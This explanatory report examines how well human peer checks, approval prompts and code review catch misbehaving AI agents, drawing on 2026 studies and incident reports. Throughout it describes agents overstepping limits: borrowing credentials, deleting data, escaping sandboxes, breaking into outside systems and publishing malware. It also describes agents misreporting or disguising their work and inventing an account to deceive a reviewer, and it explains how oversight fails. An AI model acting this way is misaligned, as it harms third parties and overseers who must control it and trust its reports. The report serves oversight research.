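# Human peer checking as a way to detect misbehaving AI agents

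## What is a human peer check on an AI agent, and what must it catch?

In a human peer check on an AI agent, a member of staff looks at something the agent has done or is about to do, to catch a mistake before it takes effect or soon after. Nurses, pilots and nuclear plant operators have checked one another's work in this way for decades. Organisations that give work to AI agents rely on the same kind of check, sometimes by design and sometimes only because people happen to be nearby.

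Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals through their own actions, with light or occasional human oversight. A deployed agent, meaning one in real use, runs commands, edits files or sends messages on someone's behalf. Much of this work is programming. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by purpose. About 56% were for writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for producing analysis or prose. Not all users are engineers. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the healthcare technology company Garner Health gave the agent to all 550 of its employees.

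Other agents serve a whole team. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account and filed bug reports, scheduled meetings, summarised chat threads and commented on shared documents, sometimes without being asked.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and submit the fix. The agent repairs the code, but the server rejects its credential, the secret token that proves which account it is using. The agent finds another developer's working credential in a nearby file and uses it to submit the fix under that developer's name.

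Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how often agents do this. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second AI model play the user and steer the session towards a situation where a credential is rejected and a colleague's valid one is close by. The three agents they tested used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 sessions out of 100. The rate may be higher for agents that actually find the credential, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. In one run the agent wrote in its reasoning that switching accounts "might be risky", but it still switched, opened a pull request (a proposal to merge new code) as the colleague, and switched back. The simulated user objected that the colleague and her team would be notified and that the work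 now carried her name. When the user asked whether the agent could close the request, it used her account again to do so.

### Three kinds of misbehaviour

An agent misbehaves when it takes an action that its user or organisation did not authorise and would object to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes: the agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, be hijacked by instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. A colleague cannot see these causes directly, so it is more useful for them to distinguish honest error, overreach in pursuit of the task, and concealed harmful action, because each leaves different evidence.

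An honest error comes from a wrong belief. The agent mistakes the colleague's token for a shared team token, or deletes a branch of code that it believes is its own. The log usually records the action accurately, and there is often a visible sign, such as a failed test, a page that stops loading or a missing file. But plenty of errors break nothing, and the agent can hide them in its summary without meaning to. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against the agent, drawn from 20,574 real coding sessions. In 22.6% of those episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its work, typically by announcing success too early.

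Overreach, in which an agent does its assigned task by means the user never allowed, is harder to spot because the task usually succeeds and the finished work may be faultless. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe a request to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested destroyed the passwords. Across 500 scenarios, the products that act without asking overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for the one that asks before it continues. Every scenario contained a trap, so the rates are presumably lower in ordinary work.

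Reading the log may not show a peer whether the agent misbehaved, either. In another of the tests by Lim and Neo, an agent came across a locked file, identified the lock as a deliberate protection, removed it, and described each step as a routine permission repair. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents through simulated workdays and found that they passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult but 69.7% of those that were difficult because they involved dealing with other people. In one task the agent, acting as a television programming director, emailed an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. To most readers that would look like an ordinary, helpful email. Five AI models read records of the two workdays on which this happened, without seeing the list of checks, and approved of the agent's conduct in all 30 readings.

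When an agent conceals a harmful action, it serves an aim that the staff do not know about, either its own or that of an outsider who has hijacked it, and it makes the record look ordinary. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that such an agent can look normal without hiding its activity entirely. The colleague's best clue is a mismatch between the agent's account and a record the agent does not control, such as the server's list of logins. Anthropic reported that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests for this.

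A real case can fit more than one of these categories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disguised a login token to keep an automated scanner from recognising it, but told its user plainly what it was doing. The scanner missed the token, but a person reading the session could have caught it.

### Five forms of check

People can meet an agent's action in five ways, which differ in when the person looks and in how much the person already knows.

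| Form of check | What the person does | In the case of the borrowed credential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance noticing | Comes across the action while doing something else | The colleague sees a notification about a pull request she never opened |
| Answering an approval prompt | Allows or refuses one action when the agent asks | The developer sees a request to switch accounts and clicks yes or no |
| Reviewing finished work | Reads the result, and perhaps the log, afterwards | A reviewer reads the code change before merging it |
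| Independent verification | Works out the right answer separately, then compares | A second engineer lists the accounts the fix should need, then looks up which ones the agent used |
| Joint authorisation (a two-person rule) | Takes part with a second authorised person, without whom the action cannot go ahead | The password store releases the token only after two people agree |

People notice an agent's misbehavior by chance only if the action produces something they will see. One team told Qadri and colleagues that its agent had left many comments on shared documents, flagging differences between versions as errors. The developers found the notifications the next morning and lost part of it to them. On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. Nobody was assigned to look for either problem, or needed to be, but a quiet change to a settings file would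 have sent no notifications.

An approval prompt shows a person an agent's action before it happens. Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. On several of its plans, an automated monitor now replaces the prompts by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Some people still prefer to check actions themselves when the stakes are high. For example, Anthropic describes an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

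Reviewers of finished work come in later and often look at the wrong thing. In the credential case the code is good, so a reviewer who reads only the code will approve it. Faulty code can also pass review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a failure that the tests exposed, and sometimes a defect that the tests missed. Participants readily found the failures that the tests exposed but often missed the other defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

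Independent verification requires more of the second person, who has to reach an answer without help from the first. If the developer says "the agent switched to the team account, can you confirm that's fine?", the second engineer already knows what answer to expect. This primed check is easy to mistake for an independent one because two people have looked.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing afterwards. The first two prevent trouble rather than detect it. Neither independent verification nor joint authorisation is among the four. The sample is small and mostly from one company, but it suggests that developers do not yet ordinarily use these more demanding checks.

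### Five steps from evidence to response

A peer check stops harm only if several steps succeed in order. The colleague whose credential the agent borrowed has to receive the notification, which she won't if she has muted that project. She then has to notice it among the others and recognize that something is wrong, rather than assume that a teammate ran a shared script. Finally, she has to tell someone, and someone has to cancel the token before the agent does further damage.

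The chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Chance of success at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A person is exposed to the evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The person notices it | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The person reads it as wrong | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| The person reports it | 0.5 | 0.075 |
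| Someone responds in time | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The whole sequence succeeds only about 6% of the time, even though no single step looks hopeless. Perfecting any one step would at best double that rate, to 12%. Even a workplace that succeeded 90% of the time at every step would stop only 59% of cases.

OpenAI told its long-running model to post some research results only to Slack, an internal chat service. The model found a way out of its restricted environment and posted them to a public code repository instead. Staff closed the posting quickly, but outsiders had already read it and used the method in their own work.

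Different forms of check strengthen different steps. An approval prompt shows someone the evidence and holds the action until that person answers, which largely takes care of exposure and timing. The person still has to notice the problem and recognize it as wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on the illustrative figures. Many oversight experiments measure roughly the same two steps, because the experimenter shows participants the evidence and asks for a verdict. A laboratory result of 0.3 is therefore compatible with 0.06 in an office where people have to come across the evidence themselves.

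### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Three measures describe how well a check performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the check detects. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. The base rate is the share of everything the checker looks at that is harmful or wrong.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. A reviewer flags 8 of the 10, for a catch rate of 80%, and also flags 99 of the 990 acceptable actions, for a false alarm rate of 10%. Only 8 of the 107 flags, or about 7%, are right. In general, with catch rate *c*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the base rate drops to 0.1% and the reviewer's catch and false alarm rates stay the same, fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. Overall accuracy is also a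 poor measure when harmful actions are rare, because a reviewer who approves all 1,000 actions is right about 99% of them without catching any of the harmful ones.

The catch rate is very hard to know outside experiments, because calculating it requires counting the misses. Tang and colleagues could count only misbehaviour that drew an objection, so their data left out problems that developers never noticed. Companies that develop AI also draw on staff reports, which have the same limitation. The records do show that correction usually depended on someone objecting. Of the 1,504 episodes that reached a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% and corrected itself in only 3%.

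### Why an agent is harder to watch than a colleague

A human colleague works at human speed, goes home at night, and often asks someone nearby for help when a password fails. The people around them learn a good deal about their work without trying.

An agent offers fewer such openings. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, each instruction from the user led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, along with some 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at an ordinary speed takes around ten minutes, before anyone opens a file to see what changed. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which is where overreach mostly occurs. Expert users, who are best placed to spot a problem, also have the most to read, as their sessions produced about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices.

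Agents also do much of their work while nobody is watching. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background. Another gave an agent an instruction, did something else, and came back to inspect the result.

Agents leave a fuller written trail than most people. But OpenAI found that when a model works for hours, days or weeks, each step can look acceptable while the full sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. A colleague who glances at the screen during such a run sees only one ordinary command.

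## How often do people catch an AI agent doing something harmful?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the harmful action, because nobody can count the harmful actions that people miss in ordinary work. Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it made auto mode, Claude Code's automated monitor, a default in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

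Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's approval prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

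The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval, about 12% to 16%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including all but six of those the testers refused.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This matters for ordinary users because developers, according to Anthropic, face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Waning attention may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one arrived may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

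The design has important strengths. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, which is closer to real work than a test full of them, and nobody had told the testers to look out for one. It is less clear how well the 13.6% figure applies to people at work, because the testers had no stake in the files. They might reasonably have assumed that a destructive command in a vendor's test environment couldn't destroy anything that mattered. If they would have stopped at the same command on an employer's server, the figure is too low.

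But the figure could also be too high. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that borrows a colleague's credential can seem to be taking a routine step. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects is larger. Anthropic published the comparison while announcing a product, and gave no examples of the commands.

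Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked people to approve individual actions as of April 2026. For Claude Code, Anthropic now reports that users approve 97% of these requests, compared with the 93% it published earlier. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

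Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, 10 of which should be refused. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99% of them. A cautious reviewer who refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless commands, would approve 97%. So would a careless reviewer who refuses only 1 of the 10, plus 29 harmless commands. The cautious reviewer catches every command that should be refused, while the careless one catches 10% of them.

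The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A 39% rejection rate shows that users are willing to tell the agent no, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring a different design or remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. A plan is also easier to judge than a shell command, which takes some skill to read and often arrives while the developer is thinking about something else. The experiment with the testers is more informative than either rate because the experimenters knew the right answer.

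Users' settings are firmer evidence that people have given up on permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, which left them no chance to refuse those commands. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete or send almost anything that a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

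*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming files, traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action, and some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the user can't check without opening the script. The counts don't measure the risk of automatic approval per session, because reports of harm leave out the sessions in which it did no damage.

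Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

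The comparison agrees with the experiment but is much weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work, or kept it further from production systems. Both percentages also describe flagged sessions, so a company can't use them to estimate how often serious harm occurs in an ordinary session. The 6.3% does show that manual approval lets some serious actions through in real projects, where users had a lot at stake.

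### Everyday actions in plain language

People are better at catching bad actions when the prompts are easier to understand and the bad actions are more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved.

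One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach, meaning actions the agent had no instruction to take, and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the necessary actions. That catch rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, probably in part because the conditions were more favourable. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The whole study took about 11 minutes. Beforehand, participants had also judged examples of an agent spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information, so these risks were fresh in their minds.

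A second group of 44 people was asked about only 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 cases of overreach, because a model had already approved the other 8. The table shows the share of each group that approved each case of overreach.

| Action beyond the assigned task | Approved by people who saw all 18 actions | Approved by people who saw only the 10 the model passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
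| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |

Most participants seem to have thought the unrequested call to the airport was helpful, or at least harmless. Without that action, the first group's catch rate would have been about 68%. The call also illustrates a problem with the measure, because Yan counts anything the task did not require as overreach, whereas an action is misbehaviour only if the user would object to it. Some of the people who approved the insurance may have wanted it. More than a third of each group also allowed a work file to be permanently deleted, which is harder to explain that way.

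In the second group, 7 of every 10 prompts concerned overreach, yet people approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group. The difference may be due to chance, but people showed no sign of being more careful after the model removed many of the harmless prompts.

Another 35 participants wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This arrangement blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. An "ask" rule therefore protects users only when they refuse the overreach. Perhaps people who had set the rules themselves felt they had already made the risky decisions, but Yan compared whole arrangements, so the experiment can't isolate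 the reason. Some later recruits also joined this group without random assignment.

### How developers supervise agents at work

Working with AI agents every day does not seem to make people better at reviewing their requests for approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered whether the company's own model could sabotage its work and how well its safeguards would prevent that. As one safeguard, employees reviewed shell commands before Claude Code ran them, unless they had already allowed commands of that type. Anthropic concluded that this review "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the task. It suspected that employees had grown less cautious because nearly every command they reviewed was harmless. Most employees also allowed code changes and simple commands, such as running tests, to go through automatically.

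Anthropic gave no catch rate for its staff, so the statement is more a judgement than a measurement. But a company has little reason to understate its safeguards, and its employees know better than most people what a misbehaving agent might do. Staff also report odd behaviour through feedback buttons and internal chat channels, especially in the first days after a new model arrives. Anthropic admitted that it had made only a modest effort to test how reliable these reports were, and that it was not confident they would reveal every important type of problem. By August it had made auto mode the default for all its internal use of Claude Code.

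The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Instead, they gave it small tasks and inspected the results. They used four shortcuts when inspecting: they assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. One developer, who had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

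Review habits varied a good deal. Another developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on the developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. The same person could be strict with an established product and lax with a prototype, which is a sensible way to divide limited attention. But the shortcuts focus attention on whether the task succeeded, so they do little to catch overreach such as the borrowed credential. Dhanorkar and colleagues published the study in June 2026 but held the interviews in July and August 2025, when their participants were delegating relatively small tasks. A quick look at the end is riskier after an agent has worked alone for hours.

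Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes data on Claude Code that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners have less need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when they see a problem.

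Users who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily catch more harm. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked why they stepped in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most interventions therefore seem to keep the work on course, and a user can be good at that without noticing a dangerous command. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop an action that does its damage in a second.

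Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% often did so. Developers were somewhat more careful where the stakes were obvious, with 21% often approving requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

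Developers who knew about the dangers did not check more closely either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who check less may run into more problems, so the result doesn't show that warnings make developers careless. But it does suggest that awareness alone won't fix the problem. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

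These results are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones. People may also skip close review because they run the agent where it can do little damage. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and requests to read secrets.

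### Looking for flaws in finished code

A reviewer of finished code has more time than someone answering a prompt, and many organisations treat this review as the main human safeguard. Anthropic requires a person to review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. This rule covers the large majority of nontrivial code that goes directly into building the company's models, but only some of the company's research code. Anthropic does not report a catch rate for these reviews.

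The person who reviews an agent's work is often the one who assigned it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how they reviewed code from agents, 63% said they compared it with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the diffs, but only 21% said they relied on another developer. Half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

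In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, two of each participant's six tasks contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 such defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so reviewers' stated confidence is a poor guide to which code needs a second review.

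In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Many of these checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have exposed the problem. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have seen nothing wrong. To expose the fault by testing, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not understand what it meant.

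After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed. One who had failed a task said the result suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". Participants caught nearly twice as many silent defects in the second half as in the first. The table shows how far they got in each half.

| Share of tasks with a silent defect in which the participant... | First half | Second half |
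|---|---|---|
| did any check beyond the compulsory one | 92% | 91% |
| checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed it | 28% | 51% |

In the second half, people targeted their checks and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the pattern suggests that reviewers do better once they have reason to expect a hidden flaw. Ordinary reviewers seldom get this sort of feedback on what they missed. Even with the warning, participants failed to fix about half of the defects.

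More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who knows the subject may be a better reviewer than someone who uses agents all day. The success rate varied even more between defects, from 8% for one to 75% for another, so no single number describes how well people review code. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults in short exercises, and a deliberately hidden weakness in a large codebase would probably be harder to find.

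Exposed passwords and keys often go unreported, even though they are in plain view in the code and ought to be easier to find. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala searched 4,022 pull requests from coding agents and found 74 genuine credentials. Neither a human reviewer nor a security tool raised a warning about 60 of them (81%) before the code was merged. The researchers credit all the warnings about the other 14 to automated tools. Human reviewers may still have spotted a few of the 60 and removed them without comment, since the researchers label these credentials "silently removed". People, rather than the agents, had added about two thirds of the credentials.

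## How have real incidents of agent misbehaviour come to light?

Unlike experiments, real incidents show who notices misbehaviour when nobody has been asked to look for it. Most of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during tests of agents' hacking skills. They are well documented because the organisations running the tests investigated afterwards and published the dates. These incidents are a useful record of who saw what and when, but they don't show how often agents misbehave in an office, because the agents had been told to attack something and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

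### Early warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they looked for the answers online. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent in training had a task it couldn't complete without the internet and tried to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes on that server.

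People noticed some of the misbehaviour early. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and found agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought the server down, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline and tightened access, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

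Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in and had investigated an alert in June, two weeks before it. They did not treat the evidence as serious enough, and part of it never reached the people who could have acted. The June alert may have seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere because network scanning is roughly what a hacking test should produce.

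Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an AI-assisted detection system connected several security signals and flagged the intrusion. The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. Its staff then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

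On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. Two days later, its security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had by then gained control of part of the company's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident only when they compared records.

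### Break-ins found in old logs

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. These six runs made up three separate incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the search and had identified all three incidents by the second.

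Claude was told in the test prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left the machines online without either company knowing. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The log contained that conclusion, but Anthropic learned of it only through the search.

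In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, which limited the spread, but Anthropic discovered its model's part in the attack only when it searched the logs.

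Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed anything. Its first search had also missed a set of runs, which it found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. In one incident in those runs, the fourth found overall, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, more than six months earlier.

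The logs were hard to interpret even after someone had opened them. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. A colleague skimming the same log would have seen the same reassuring explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

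### A student who thought he had caught a human

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in the last week of July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source project would lead it to its target. It proposed a change containing hidden malware to the project's code.

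Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had no role in the project. He told Reuters (2026) that he had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for software to work on to improve his portfolio. He came across the proposed change, recognised the malware and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless and backed up its claim from a second account, which it had created in the name of a German engineer. Demir began to doubt himself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help examine it, which confirmed his suspicion. The project's developer refused the change.

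AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had shut down every run within an hour. The monitoring had picked up a side effect of the attack. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

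Demir very probably noticed before AISI did, because AISI stopped all its agents within an hour of the alert, and the agent was still running when it argued with him. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of the run, which lasted about 34.5 hours and included both the malicious proposal and the public warning. Demir therefore spotted a change in less than a day and a half, in a project he had no duty to watch.

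Demir's warning protected the project but did not alert AISI. He believed he was dealing with a human hacker, and nothing about the accounts pointed to a government laboratory. He told the developer, who could refuse the code. The people who could switch off the agent had to find it by other means. AISI attributes the good outcome partly to human review, but says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

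### A contributor who seemed eager to help

On 7 April 2026, an agent began acting through a contributor's account at Fedora, another open-source project, which develops a version of the Linux operating system. From 12 May it was doing so regularly. It assigned dozens of bug reports to the account, closed others without good reason and proposed faulty fixes. AI Beat (2026) reports that Yanko Kaneti noticed suspicious changes in the bug tracker and flagged them after about seven weeks. Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the project, then reviewed everything the account had done that year and posted his findings to Fedora's mailing lists.

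Other people had been dealing with the agent directly for some time. A member of the team that maintains Fedora's installer wrote that they had spent many hours reviewing proposals from what looked like a keen newcomer. The exchanges began to seem off after a while, though the replies were "a bit weird, but still plausible". When one maintainer objected to an incorrect fix, the agent kept producing justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The team later reversed the change, but two related ones had already gone out in an installer release, according to It's FOSS.

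Nobody has established who ran the agent. The account's owner said someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson thought this possible, but could not rule out that the owner had run the agent himself, or that an intruder was still writing from the owner's email address. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious. Fedora objected to what the agent did, but the person running it may have wanted it to act that way.

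The two open-source cases differ mainly in the evidence available to reviewers. Demir could run the code and get a definite answer. The Fedora reviewers had a series of odd but reasonable-sounding replies, and most probably saw only the few bug reports about their own software. The problem became obvious when Williamson put together the account's whole history.

### Actions stopped before they ran

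In describing auto mode, Anthropic gives three examples of actions by its own internal agents that the automated monitor blocked:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete others, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
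- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

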